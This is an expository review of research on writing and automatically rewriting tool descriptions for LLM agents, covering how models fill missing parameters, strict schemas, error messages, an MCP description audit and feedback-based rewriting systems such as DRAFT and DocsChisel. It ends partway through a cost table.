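In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured what models do when a value is missing. They began with 600 correct runs for each of four models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-Plus and ToolLLaMA-v2, an open model trained for tool use. They then repeated the runs, changing one thing at a time in the user's request, the tool's documentation or the tools' results, and compared the new arguments with the originals.

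When one value was deleted from the request, 42% to 59% of runs contained a value that departed from the task. Part of this was noise, since some models also departed from the task in about a fifth of runs after a harmless change, such as a different naming style in a tool's output. Subtracting the rate for that change leaves an effect of roughly 30 to 55 percentage points.

Some increase was inevitable, since the correct value was in the deleted text. But only 3% to 10% of these runs left out a needed parameter. The models usually filled in a value, even without a strict mode to force them. In some cases where the deletion caused no failure, the request still contained the information in another form, such as "Japanese language" without the code "ja". In others, the model called a second tool that could supply the missing value.

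These models are old, and current ones may well ask or look things up more often. The test also used single-turn conversations, so nobody could answer a model's questions. Its results therefore show what models do when they can't get an answer, as when an agent works through a queue of tasks overnight.

A description can tell the model what to do before it starts the call. For the refund tool, it might read:

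```text
Refunds one order in full. This cannot be undone.

order_id: Copy this from the result of list_orders. Never construct
an ID. If the user could mean more than one order, ask which one
before calling this tool. If list_orders returns nothing, tell the
user and do not call this tool.
```

The text gives the source of the value, a reason to ask, and a way to stop. Adding "order_id is required" would only repeat the schema, and it might encourage the agent to guess.

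Sometimes it is better to remove the parameter. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. If the user chose an order from a menu earlier, the application can offer `submit_refund()` with no parameters and add the order ID itself, so the model can't invent one. For values that really are optional, developers can allow null and state what it means, so that the model has an alternative to guessing.

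### Failures from the documentation and failures from the model

Xiong and colleagues sorted parameter failures into five categories: missing information, redundant information (such as an unrequested limit on the number of results), hallucinated parameter names, values that don't fit the task, and values that violate the tool's specification. They concluded that hallucinated names come mainly from the model and that the other four come mainly from its inputs.

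The evidence for the claim about names is that changes to the request, the documentation or the results hardly affected the rate of hallucinated names. These names appeared in fewer than 4% of runs whatever was changed, and in fewer than 1.5% for every model except Qwen2.5-Plus, so better text could have prevented few errors of this kind. A strict mode prevents all of them, because the mask blocks any name that isn't in the schema.

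When Xiong and colleagues changed the parameter types given in the documentation, 20% to 24% of runs contained values that broke the original specification. No other change to the documentation pushed this above 5%. The models followed the types they read, and strict mode would have forced them to. If a strict schema wrongly declares an integer as a string, the model will produce a string every time.

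Deleting the descriptions of required parameters had a smaller effect that varied by model. ToolLLaMA-v2 left out needed information in 22% of these runs, compared with at most 11% under any other change. GPT-4o-mini did so in 15%, compared with at most 10%, and the other two models showed little or no difference. GPT-3.5-Turbo instead added unrequested parameters in 12.5% of runs, compared with about 5% under most other changes.

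A test at IBM added text instead. In *Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs*, Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues had a language model write fuller descriptions and example values for 42 operations of a sales platform and 86 of Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of servers. They then counted parameter errors in calls where the agent had picked the right tool.

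Parameter descriptions reduced type errors and missing parameters for Llama 3.3 70B, and adding examples reduced them further. The larger Llama 3.1 405B kept treating most parameters as strings even with the extra text, a failure that constrained decoding would prevent. The smallest model, Granite 8B, struggled with the longer text on Kubernetes, where many parameters have similar names.

Examples may matter less for newer models. OpenAI cautions that adding them can hurt reasoning models' performance, and Hasan and colleagues found that examples could be removed from descriptions without loss. Examples are also risky when the user has left out a value, because the model may copy a plausible one from the description. A made-up order number in a description should therefore be one that the server will always reject.

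### Eight kinds of failed call

Strict modes and descriptions prevent different failures. In the table below, "reduces" means that a description makes the failure less likely but does not rule it out.

| Failure | Example | Strict mode | Description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing field | No `location` in a weather call | Prevents, but may cause an invented value | Reduces |
| Unknown field | A `query` that the tool doesn't have | Prevents | Little effect |
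| Wrong type | `"2"` instead of `2` | Prevents | Reduces |
| Value outside an `enum` | `"kelvin"` | Prevents, apart from capitals at Anthropic | Reduces |
| Wrong format | "4 May" instead of `2026-05-04` | Prevents if `format` or `pattern` covers it | Reduces |
| Invented identifier | A well-formed ID for no real order | Doesn't prevent | Reduces, by naming the source of the ID |
| Broken cross-parameter rule | `period` together with a date | Prevents only if the schema nests the alternatives | Reduces |
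| Valid but wrong value | Weather for the wrong Lima | Doesn't prevent | Reduces if the text resolves the ambiguity |

In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a user asks about Australia, and the tool has a `region` parameter that takes an abbreviation. If the agent passes "Australia", the call fails. If it passes "US", the tool accepts the call and the agent continues with data for the wrong country. Strict mode with an `enum` of country codes would block "Australia" but still allow "US".

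Neither remedy guarantees a correct identifier. An ID can have the right form and come from the right tool but refer to an order that someone has since deleted. Only the server can check this, so server-side validation is still necessary in strict mode.

### Error messages after a failed call

When the server rejects a call, the model next has to work with the error message. Under MCP, clients should show the model this message, but the developer decides what it contains.

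Xiong and colleagues observed that models sometimes concluded a task was unsolvable after several failed calls, and that thin error messages kept them from adjusting. They recommend redesigning the messages but didn't test different wordings, so the details are a matter of judgement. These are three possible replies to an invented order ID:

```text
A: 400 Bad Request
B: order_id must be ORD- followed by five digits.
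C: No order has the ID ORD-11111. The refund did not run.
   Call list_orders to get this user's order IDs.
```

Message A doesn't indicate what the model should change. Message B would suit a badly formatted ID, but here it helps the model invent a more convincing one. Message C identifies the bad value and where to find a real one. It also states that no money has moved, which matters because an agent that wrongly believes a refund went through will report it to the user, and one that is unsure may send it twice.

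An error message should also list every problem in the call. Claude retries only a few times, so if a validator reports one problem at a time, Claude may stop retrying before it fixes a call with four problems.

A valid but wrong value produces no error, so the result has to include enough information for the agent to notice the mistake. A weather tool that returns only "18°C" doesn't show which place it looked up. If it returns "18°C in Lima, Ohio, United States", the agent can compare the place with the user's request and call again if they don't match.

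## An audit of 856 tools and the effect of expanding their descriptions

Anthropic and OpenAI advise developers to write detailed tool descriptions. In a study that appeared in February 2026, Hasan and colleagues checked whether public tools follow this kind of advice and whether agents perform better with tools that do. They scored the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers, had a model expand the descriptions of the tools in a benchmark, and ran four agent models with the expanded text. *97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken* (Tiwari, 2026) gives the same headline figures and dates the study's latest revision to 31 May.

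### Six components and a jury of three models

To decide what a good description contains, Hasan and colleagues began with Anthropic's documentation. They added 15 sources that OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, found for them, among them blog posts, tutorials and three Reddit discussions. Two of the researchers read these independently and arrived at six components:

| Component | What a top score requires | Sources that mention it (of 15) | Tools that fell short |
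| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | What the tool does, how it behaves and what it returns | 9 | 56.0% |
| Guidelines | When to use the tool and when not to | 4 | 89.3% |
| Limitations | What the tool doesn't return and where it stops working | 2 | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | The type, meaning and effect of every parameter | 8 | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | Four or more sentences of substance | 3 | 79.1% |
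| Examples | Prose that is clear without its examples | 3 | 77.9% |

Each component gets a score from 1 to 5, and 3 is the minimum acceptable score. For the purpose component, 1 means the purpose is missing or unclear, 3 means the description gives a basic explanation without details of behaviour or output, and 5 means it precisely explains the tool's purpose, behaviour and output.

GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B independently scored each component of every description. A component is defective if its three scores average below 3. For example, `airbnb_search` received 3, 2 and 3 for purpose, an average of about 2.7, so its purpose is considered unclear. Hasan and colleagues call these defects "smells", a software engineering term for signs of likely problems that aren't errors in themselves.

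The three models mostly agreed when they applied the rubric. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.76 and 0.90 for five components and 0.62 for examples. This agreement doesn't show that a person, or an agent in the middle of a task, would find the same descriptions unclear, and no human raters scored them for comparison.

### What 97.1% means

All but 25 of the 856 tools (97.1%) had at least one defect. The figure is so high partly because a tool has to pass on every component to count as having none. While 376 tools passed on the purpose component, only 89 passed on both purpose and guidelines, and 64 passed on purpose, guidelines and limitations.

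The audit's standard is also strict, so a description marked as having an "unclear purpose" can be clear but lack detail. One of the low-scoring descriptions, for PayPal's official `create_invoice` tool, reads "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Most people would understand what this tool does, but the description doesn't specify whether it also sends the invoice to the customer or what it returns.

Some of the scoring rules penalise reasonable choices. A description of one or two brief sentences scores 2 for length, even if the tool is simple. Parameters "only provided in schema form" score 1, so a developer who explains each parameter inside the input schema, as in the `get_weather` definition, could get the lowest score even though the model receives those explanations.

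The 23 official servers, from organisations such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft, did not differ significantly from the 80 community servers on any component. The sample of 103 servers wasn't random, since they all came from four earlier benchmark studies, and it was far smaller than the one Wang and colleagues collected.

The audit has influenced how others grade tools. According to Tiwari, Glama based its scores for tool definitions on this research. In *Why Most MCP Tools Fail Silently And How to Measure It*, Shree cites the audit's figures as a reason to score definitions. Tiwari's list of Glama's criteria includes conciseness, whereas the audit's rubric rewards length.

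### How a model expanded the descriptions

Hasan and colleagues then produced new descriptions for the tools in the benchmark:

1. GPT-4.1 mini received each tool's description and schema, along with the rubric, and wrote a fuller version without examples.
2. The researchers wrote at least two tasks for each tool, one that should succeed and one that should return an error or nothing. They ran these in Claude Desktop, an app that can call MCP tools, and saved the calls and results.
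3. GPT-4.1 mini combined its first version with these records into five separate texts: purpose, guidelines, limitations, parameter explanation and examples.

For the Yahoo Finance tool, one task was to find Salesforce's share price on 2 December 2020. The call used the same start and end date and returned nothing, because this version of the tool needs two different dates. Nothing in the schema indicates this, and a model couldn't have added it by only rephrasing the old description. The new descriptions therefore contain new facts as well as better wording, and the benchmark can't separate their effects.

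When the jury scored the new descriptions, every component improved, and median scores rose from between 1 and 2 to between 4.7 and 5. This was almost inevitable, because GPT-4.1 mini wrote the descriptions to satisfy the rubric and was also one of the three judges. To find out whether the new descriptions were more useful, the researchers had to test them with agents.

### Four agents and 231 tasks

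They used MCP-Universe, a benchmark that Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025) built at Salesforce. It has 231 tasks in six domains, such as planning a route with Google Maps or analysing a portfolio with Yahoo Finance data. Programs check each result. Some check its format, some compare it with a fixed correct answer, and others compare it with a current answer that they fetch, such as today's price of a flight. An agent succeeds at a task only if its result passes every check.

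Luo and colleagues made the tasks hard by replacing any that a model could easily complete without tools or solve consistently within five tries. GPT-5, the best model they tested, completed 43.7% of them.

Hasan and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Coder (480 billion parameters), GLM-4.5 (355 billion) and Qwen3-Next (80 billion). They added a small module to the client that replaces tool descriptions before they reach the model, so the servers didn't have to change. Agent developers can do the same with servers they don't control.

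Running the whole benchmark once takes 200 to 300 million tokens and costs $75 to $600 per model. To save money, the researchers ran only Qwen3-Next with both the original and the new descriptions. They ran the other three models with only the new descriptions and compared the results with those Luo and colleagues had published for the original ones.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average share of checks passed | Average steps |
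| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% → 29.4% | 0.41 → 0.47 | 5.24 → 8.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% → 26.0% | 0.38 → 0.43 | 7.78 → 14.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% → 25.3% | 0.41 → 0.45 | 7.33 → 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% → 21.2% | 0.33 → 0.39 | 9.46 → 6.97 |

The headline gain of 5.85 percentage points in task success is the median of the four models' gains, which range from 0.6 to 11.3 points. The 15.12% rise in partial completion is relative, and in absolute terms the average share of checks passed rose by between 0.04 and 0.06.

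Qwen3-Next provides the best evidence because its two runs used the same setup. It completed 36 tasks with the original descriptions and 49 with the new ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). Hasan and colleagues attach this p-value to the median of 5.85 points, but the test needs results for each task under both descriptions, which they had only for Qwen3-Next. Because this model has a smaller context window, its new descriptions contained only the purpose, guidelines and limitations, so the clearest gain in the study came from a partial expansion.

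### Results by domain

The next table converts the published percentages into numbers of completed tasks:

| Domain (tasks) | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-Coder | GLM-4.5 | Qwen3-Next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance (40) | 16 → 23 | 20 → 29 | 20 → 27 | 20 → 26 |
| Repository management (33) | 2 → 7 | 1 → 6 | Not run | 6 → 6 |
| 3D design (19) | 5 → 6 | 5 → 4 | 5 → 5 | 0 → 2 |
| Location and navigation (45) | 4 → 14 | 4 → 7 | 8 → 8 | 5 → 6 |
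| Browser automation (39) | 9 → 10 | 10 → 9 | 6 → 6 | 5 → 5 |
| Web search (55) | 6 → 6 | 6 → 5 | 15 → 10 | 0 → 4 |

Hasan and colleagues give Qwen3-Coder's original success rate in finance as 40%, but Luo and colleagues reported 50%. This section uses the 50% figure, so the gain is 22.5 points instead of 32.5. The domain results for GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 also don't quite add up to their overall rates. Neither discrepancy changes the median gain.

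Performance fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and domain, which the study reports as 16.67%. Each combination covers a whole set of tasks with every tool rewritten at once, so the figure doesn't give the odds that rewriting a single tool will do harm, although Tiwari describes it as a rewrite making things worse "one time in six".

Three of the four regressions are one task each, which is less than agents' results vary from run to run. The fourth is GLM-4.5 in web search, which fell from 15 tasks to 10. The researchers had replaced the benchmark's search server to avoid a query limit, and the new server may have caused the drop. Qwen3-Next used the new server in both runs, and its web search results improved.

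Finance is the only domain in which all four models improved. Luo and colleagues had noticed that models often gave the stock-price tool identical start and end dates, which caused errors. The new description was based partly on a record of this mistake, so it could include a warning about it.

Luo and colleagues had instead let agents experiment with the tools before starting the tasks. In finance, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 55% to 62.5% but didn't help GPT-4.1. With the new descriptions, GPT-4.1 gained 17.5 points in finance, perhaps because the descriptions already included the results of such experiments.

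### Whether agents really took more steps

The 67.46% rise in steps is also a median across the four models, and it probably overstates the effect of the expanded descriptions. The published baselines for three of the models come from Luo and colleagues, who counted steps only in successful tasks. Hasan and colleagues define their average over all tasks, and their worked example includes a failed one. Failed tasks can continue until the agent reaches the benchmark's step limit, so including them would tend to raise the average even if the descriptions had not changed.

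Qwen3-Next, the only model run with both the original and the new descriptions, took 26% fewer steps on average with the new ones. But Hasan and colleagues also report that 74% of its tasks took more steps. If both figures cover all 231 tasks, the remaining quarter must have taken an average of more than 12 fewer steps each. The study therefore doesn't establish whether longer descriptions usually add steps to an agent's work, or how many they add.

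Hasan and colleagues suggest that richer descriptions encourage agents to explore more. In one Google Maps task, Qwen3-Next went from 9 steps to 19 and passed 10 of the 11 checks instead of 8. Depending on the model, 41% to 55% of the tasks that took more steps also passed a larger share of their checks. These results fit their explanation, which they didn't test. They report success rates but not step counts for the shorter descriptions they tried, so the results don't show which part of a description adds steps.

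The extra steps may have other causes. An agent that learns about a limit on response size may split one large request into several, and one of the researchers' recorded tasks for the stock-price tool called for this. A better description might also keep an agent working on a task it would otherwise have abandoned. In both cases, the extra steps could be worthwhile.

Some steps are needed because of how a tool is designed, and no description can remove them. *AT-AT* (2026) introduces a system that improves tools using execution traces. In one example, a customer wants roaming enabled on one of three phone lines. With only the descriptions edited, the agent still completed the task, but it got back three line IDs, had to ask the customer which line they meant, and then looked up two of them before it found the right one. When the system could also change the tools, it added one that finds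 a line by its phone number, and the agent enabled roaming immediately.

### The cost in tokens

Longer descriptions cost tokens even if the agent takes no extra steps. The model reads the definitions again at every step, so as a rough estimate:

`definition tokens read = number of steps × total length of the definitions`

Suppose an agent has 20 tools, and a rewrite expands each definition from 60 tokens to 300. At GPT-4.1's original average of 5.24 steps, the definitions take up about 6,300 tokens per task before the rewrite and 31,400 after it. If the average also rises to 8.08 steps, the total is about 48,500. Hasan and colleagues measure overhead by counting steps, which leaves out the added length of the definitions.

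Space in the context window can be a bigger problem than price. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that tool definitions, the user's input, the model's reasoning and the tools' results all share that window, so an agent with many tools can run out of room before it finishes. Hasan and colleagues ran into this limit. They shortened the descriptions for Qwen3-Next, and in browser automation they left out examples for every model because they were too long.

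*An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) analysed 399 pieces of user feedback about connecting MCP tools. The feedback included reports of tools that failed because their descriptions were too long, and of prompts of about 11,700 tokens, 40% of which were MCP instructions.

One way to make room for better descriptions is to offer fewer tools. When Luo and colleagues connected unrelated servers, bringing the total to 94 tools, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on location tasks fell from 22% to 11%. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark built on personal apps, agents also did better when they saw only the tools from the servers they needed. More detailed explanations of tools and parameters tended to help too, by amounts that varied between models.

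### Which parts of a description can go

Hasan and colleagues also tested shorter versions of their descriptions on five combinations of model and domain. One version dropped only the examples, and each of the others kept the purpose and one other component. The table shows the share of tasks completed. Its first row gives the published results for the original descriptions.

| Description | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Location, GPT-4.1 | Repository, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 |
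| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 40.0% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| All components | 57.5% | 31.0% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| All except examples | 55.0% | 26.7% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5% | 24.5% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 16.4% |
| Purpose and examples | 62.5% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 26.3% | 10.9% |
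| Purpose and parameter explanation | 40.0% | 20.0% | 6.1% | 15.8% | 18.2% |

No version of the descriptions worked best in every domain. In finance, descriptions with only the purpose and guidelines beat the full ones by ten points. With these shorter descriptions, GPT-4.1 completed as many finance tasks as GPT-5 had with the original descriptions. In location tasks, the full descriptions worked best.

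To explain the finance result, Hasan and colleagues looked at the text for the stock-price tool. Its guidelines have the agent set the end date one day late, because the tool leaves out the last day. Its limitations include the sentence "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability", which gives an agent nothing to act on. They think such sentences weakened the full description, which is plausible, but they didn't rerun the tasks without the sentence. The example does show why someone should read a model's rewrite before using it.

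Removing the examples made no statistically significant difference. Across the five combinations, the agents completed 57 of 192 tasks with the full descriptions and 52 without examples. Each combination had so few tasks that the test could easily miss a modest loss, and examples helped one of the models that Agarwal and colleagues tested. But examples take up a lot of space, so a developer who needs to shorten a description could reasonably try cutting them first.

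Together, the best short versions from each combination completed 61 tasks, slightly more than the full description. But the researchers chose these versions after seeing the results, and the best of five runs will often look good by chance. The short and full versions also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which the researchers took as a sign that the short ones kept most of the useful guidance. Part of that overlap must come from the tasks themselves, since both versions failed on the same 120 of the 192 tasks.

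Hasan and colleagues built their rubric from published advice, so it could include recommendations that are widely repeated but untested and ineffective. Parameter explanations were the second most common recommendation in the 15 sources, yet adding them to the purpose gave the lowest or joint lowest success rate among the new descriptions in three of the five combinations. Some of these explanations may have repeated the input schema.

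A direct test would check whether agents make fewer errors with tools whose original descriptions scored higher, or compare descriptions of equal length that differ in one component. The benchmark results show that adding a lot of relevant information to thin descriptions can help, but not that a description scoring 5 will work better than one scoring 3.

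## DocsChisel and earlier systems that rewrite descriptions from feedback

Hasan and colleagues wrote every new description to the same six-part plan. Other systems run a tool or an agent, have a language model read what went wrong, and change the description to prevent the same mistake. DocsChisel, which researchers at Fudan University released in August 2026, revises descriptions using the tasks an agent fails. Four earlier methods led up to it, the first of which used no feedback.

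### Templates, trial calls and separate editors

API documentation comes in many formats and often surrounds the useful part with links and marketing. In *EASYTOOL*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2025) used a model to condense it into a short, standard template. This saves tokens but has little effect on agents' success rates. In a later test in *PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), EasyTool raised the success rates of three models by 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points and lowered GPT-4o's by 1.7. EasyTool never calls the tool, so it cannot discover facts missing from the documentation. It also handles each tool separately. The *EASYTOOL* preprint (2024) lists this as a limitation and suggests that describing dependencies among tools could help.

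DRAFT adds trial calls. Qu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Mastery*, gave a language model three roles. An explorer invents a user's request and calls the tool. An analyzer compares the result with the current description and suggests changes. A rewriter then makes the changes and proposes what to try next. To keep the trials varied, the explorer discards any request that is too similar to an earlier one. The loop runs for at most five rounds and stops early once two successive versions are nearly the same:

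`similarity = (cosine similarity + BLEU) / 2`

Cosine similarity compares the meaning of the two texts using numerical representations, and BLEU measures how many short word sequences they share. DRAFT stops when the average of the two scores exceeds 0.75.

With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of runs that contained the correct calls in the correct order rose from 71% to 88% on a set of 54 film-database APIs. On 40 Spotify APIs it rose from 28% to 70%, although an agent that could backtrack after a mistake reached 65% with the original descriptions. When Qu and colleagues removed the early stop, the extra rounds lowered the film-database score from 88% to 80%.

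They published all five rounds for one tool, which looks up a person's television credits, and these show how a description can go wrong:

| Round | Trial call | Result | Change to the description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No ID | "Invalid id" error | Requires a valid `person_id` |
| 2 | No ID | The same error | Mentions the error's status code and message |
| 3 | ID 12345 | A directing credit for *Knight Rider* | Explains the `cast` and `crew` lists |
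| 4 | ID 99999 | "Not found" error | Promises a `success` flag in the response |
| 5 | ID 24680 | A sound credit for *Jesus of Nazareth* | States that there is no `success` flag |

In these trials, error responses had the flag and successful ones did not. The rewriter turned a single observation into a general rule in round 4 and into the opposite rule in round 5. Neither rule would help an agent much, since an agent can already see whether a response has the flag.

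DRAFT never added the more useful fact to the description, namely which other tool turns a name into an ID. An agent needs to know this when a user gives only a name. In the first two rounds, the invented user asked about an actor by name, and the explorer had no ID to pass. DRAFT's explorer concentrates on requests that take a single call to one tool, so it was unlikely to find the other tool.

Temporary faults during trial calls can also end up in the rewritten descriptions. DRAFT's new description of a QR code generator includes a warning about connection timeouts and advice to retry, presumably because a trial call timed out. That warning takes up space in every later prompt, even if the server has since recovered.

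Play2Prompt, built by Fang and colleagues, reverses the order of the trials by first experimenting until it finds a call that works and then writing a user request that the call would answer. Each request therefore comes with a correct call, so Play2Prompt can use these pairs to score new versions of the documentation. It prioritizes requests that the agent gets wrong with the original documentation, because easy ones wouldn't show which version is better.

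At run time, Play2Prompt gives the agent both the new documentation and some of the generated examples. On StableToolBench, a benchmark of web APIs, most of the gain came from the examples. For the three models with separate results, the examples alone added 3.7 to 4.7 points, while the documentation alone added 1.3 to 2.8. The documentation may matter more when the original is poor. When Fang and colleagues deleted about half of the parameter descriptions from another benchmark, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 77.8%, and the full method brought it back to 87.3%.

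*Verification-Guided Context Optimization for Tool Calling via Hierarchical LLMs-as-editors* (Li, You and colleagues at Amazon, December 2025) divides the work among three editors by type of error. The first edits the summaries that a search system uses to shortlist ten tools, the second edits the descriptions from which the agent selects a tool, and the third edits the parameter schemas. Each editor receives only failures of the type it handles, along with the correct answers, and the system keeps an edit only if it raises the score.

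Some of the edits are tiny. For requests about two products at once, the selection editor changed the description of `get_product` to specify "a single product ID per call". The next table gives results on 100 tools, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the editor and Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the agent:

| Stage | Original text | DRAFT | Separate editors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortlisting the right tools | 79.0% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
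| Tool selection | 71.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Parameter filling | 57.5% | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| All three multiplied | 32.5% | 56.3% | 61.0% |

DocsChisel leads DRAFT by at most three points at any stage, and the lead looks larger in the last row because multiplying the stage scores compounds it. DocsChisel also needs correct answers from people, which DRAFT, as Qu and colleagues designed it, does not.

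The parameter editor can also add parameters, which is riskier than rewording them. For an `ip_geolocation` tool whose parameter list was empty, it wrote three, including a `batch_mode` switch, which it inferred from requests such as one that listed several IP addresses. Li and colleagues scored calls by parsing them and comparing them with reference answers, so they couldn't tell from the test whether the real tool has such a switch. Unless developers check edits like this against the code, the agent may start making calls that the server rejects.

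### Adding and removing one field at a time

All four methods assume that a good description is good for every agent. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption before building their own system. They collected the documentation of 24,955 tools from 14 datasets and sorted its contents into 17 kinds of information, which they call fields. Two-thirds of the tools came from a single dataset, so they counted how many datasets, rather than how many tools, had each field.

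| Field | Datasets that include it (of 14) |
| --- | --- |
| Tool name, description of what the tool does | 14 |
| Parameter names, parameter types | 13 |
| Parameter descriptions | 12 |
| Flag for required parameters | 10 |
| Flag for optional parameters | 7 |
| Description of the returned values | 5 |
| Usage examples | 4 |
| Default values | 3 |
| Advice on when to use the tool | 2 |
| Conditions or restrictions on calls | 2 |

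The rarest fields are those that explain when an agent should call a tool and when it should not. Hasan and colleagues found a similar gap in MCP servers, where nearly nine in ten tools did not adequately describe guidelines and limitations.

Lu and colleagues then measured how much each field affected the agent's task success. This part of the study was much smaller and used only the 26 office tools in the WorkBench benchmark. They tested each field by removing it from documentation that had it and adding it where it was missing, drawing on the tool's code and on records of correct runs where necessary. They kept everything else the same. On average, one such change raised or lowered task success by 6.34 percentage points.

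Whether a field helped or hurt often depended on the task. With GPT-4o, adding the flag for required parameters raised success by 2.50 points in data analysis and 0.75 in calendar tasks but lowered it by 5.61 in email tasks. The effect also depended on the model, as removing the flag for optional parameters hurt GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success by 7.5 points. Across the three models, 12 of the 17 fields helped in one case and hurt in another. Lu and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of fields suits every agent.

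The reversals are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may still be right. If none of the 17 fields had any effect and every measured change was noise, three results would share a sign a quarter of the time, so about 13 fields would appear to reverse across three models. The study found 12 reversals across the models and 11 across the three task domains. Lu and colleagues describe repeated runs for their later evaluation but not for this experiment, so it is unclear how many of the reversals would recur if the experiment were repeated.

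The consistent results are more useful to someone writing a description. Adding conditions on when to call a tool helped in all three domains, by 0.75 to 11.25 points. Removing the label for a tool's domain, such as email or calendar, hurt in all three, by 3.75 to 13.75 points.

### How DocsChisel revises a description

If the right fields vary from one agent to another, a rewriting system has to watch the agent it is writing for. DocsChisel therefore needs a set of realistic requests with known correct outcomes. It groups the tools by domain and handles them one at a time:

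1. **Run the agent.** The agent attempts the requests that involve the tool, using the original documentation. DocsChisel saves the execution traces, including the successful ones.
2. **Diagnose.** A language model reads each failed trace beside the documentation and the correct outcome. It notes what the agent did wrong and which fields might be responsible.
3. **Plan.** The model proposes to add, remove or refine particular fields and gives a reason for each change. It then merges the proposals from different traces and resolves conflicts.
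4. **Generate.** The model applies the plan to the original documentation.
5. **Rerun.** The agent tries the requests again with the new text for this one tool. DocsChisel records any regression, meaning a request that succeeded before and now fails.
6. **Compare.** A version becomes a candidate if it does at least as well as the original on a separate validation set.

After five rounds, DocsChisel keeps the candidate with the highest validation score, and the shortest one if several tie.

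Step 4 avoids a weakness of DRAFT by starting each version from the original description, so a mistaken sentence from round 2 doesn't automatically carry over into round 3. Written notes do carry over, covering common failures, changes that worked and edits that caused regressions. All the tools in a domain share these notes, so a lesson from one email tool can inform the description of the next.

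Regressions are recorded in the notes but don't by themselves disqualify a version, because versions are chosen by validation score. That score is based on little data, since the study had 207 validation requests for 74 tools. Some requests involve several tools and count for each of them, but many choices between versions must still have depended on a handful of tasks.

The five methods differ most in the evidence they work from:

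| Method | Evidence | Correct answers from people | Check on the new text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EasyTool | Existing documentation | Only for examples in its prompt | None |
| DRAFT | Its own trial calls | No | None, but it stops when the text settles |
| Play2Prompt | Its own trial calls | No | Score on requests it generated |
| Separate editors | Failed calls, sorted by type | Yes | Score must rise |
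| DocsChisel | Failed traces of whole tasks | Yes | Validation score, with regressions noted |

Trial calls carry little risk when a tool only reads data, but they are a bad idea for a tool that issues refunds, unless the developer has a test environment. Traces of failed tasks exist only after an agent has used the tool, so Guo and colleagues trained Trace-Free+ to rewrite descriptions without them.

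### Large relative gains and modest absolute rates

Lu and colleagues tested DocsChisel on 74 tools in nine domains, with 2,072 requests from WorkBench and another benchmark, API-Bank. They used half of the requests in the rewriting loop, a tenth for validation and the remaining 829 for the final test. They repeated the whole rewriting process three times and tested each result five times. They measured task success and tool correctness, which is the share of requests for which the agent used exactly the right set of tools.

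DocsChisel raised tool correctness by 34.69% and task success by 95.89% compared with the original documentation. These relative gains depend heavily on the starting rate. When Lu and colleagues average over the nine domains alone, the gain in task success is 194%, partly because agents using the original documentation succeeded so rarely in some domains.

Absolute rates are available for one setting, data analysis with GPT-4o as the agent. The first three rows below show DocsChisel with different models rewriting the descriptions. The last row is calculated from the relative gains that Lu and colleagues report over the better of EasyTool and DRAFT on each measure.

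| Who rewrote the documentation | Tool correctness | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DocsChisel with GPT-4o | 47.5% | 21.3% |
| DocsChisel with GLM-5 | 73.8% | 35.6% |
| DocsChisel with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.8% | 56.3% |
| Best earlier system | About 91% | About 34% |

With the best rewriter, DocsChisel leads by about 22 percentage points in task success but only about three in choosing tools. The earlier systems already led the agent to the right tools in this domain, so most of the improvement must have come from the values the agent passed or the order of its calls. The agent still failed 44% of the tasks. Lu and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to poor planning and incomplete requests, which no description can fix.

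The choice of rewriting model made more difference than the choice of method. The same loop produced 56% task success with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the rewriter and 21% with GPT-4o, well below the best earlier system. GPT-4o was also the agent in this test, so using the same model for both jobs evidently doesn't guarantee the best descriptions. Li and colleagues found a smaller difference between models, with a combined score of 61% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the editor, 51% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 49% with Llama 3.3. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably use a strong model to rewrite the descriptions once and a cheaper one to run the agent every day.

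Repeated rounds also helped, but only with the shared notes. The reported gains imply that task success in data analysis was about 31% after one round and 56% after five. Without the notes, it was still near 32% after five rounds. In a production agent at Microsoft, by contrast, a single rewrite was enough.

The comparison with EasyTool and DRAFT favours DocsChisel because only DocsChisel learned from 1,036 requests with known answers, drawn from the same benchmarks and domains as the test. A fairer comparison would give all three systems this material, for instance by feeding the failed traces to DRAFT's analyzer.

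Lu and colleagues also report what each system costs per tool:

| System | Length of the result (tokens) | Tokens used to rewrite | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 153 | – | – |
| EasyTool | 83 | 238 | 0.23 |
| DRAFT | 190 | 4,784 | 2.26 |
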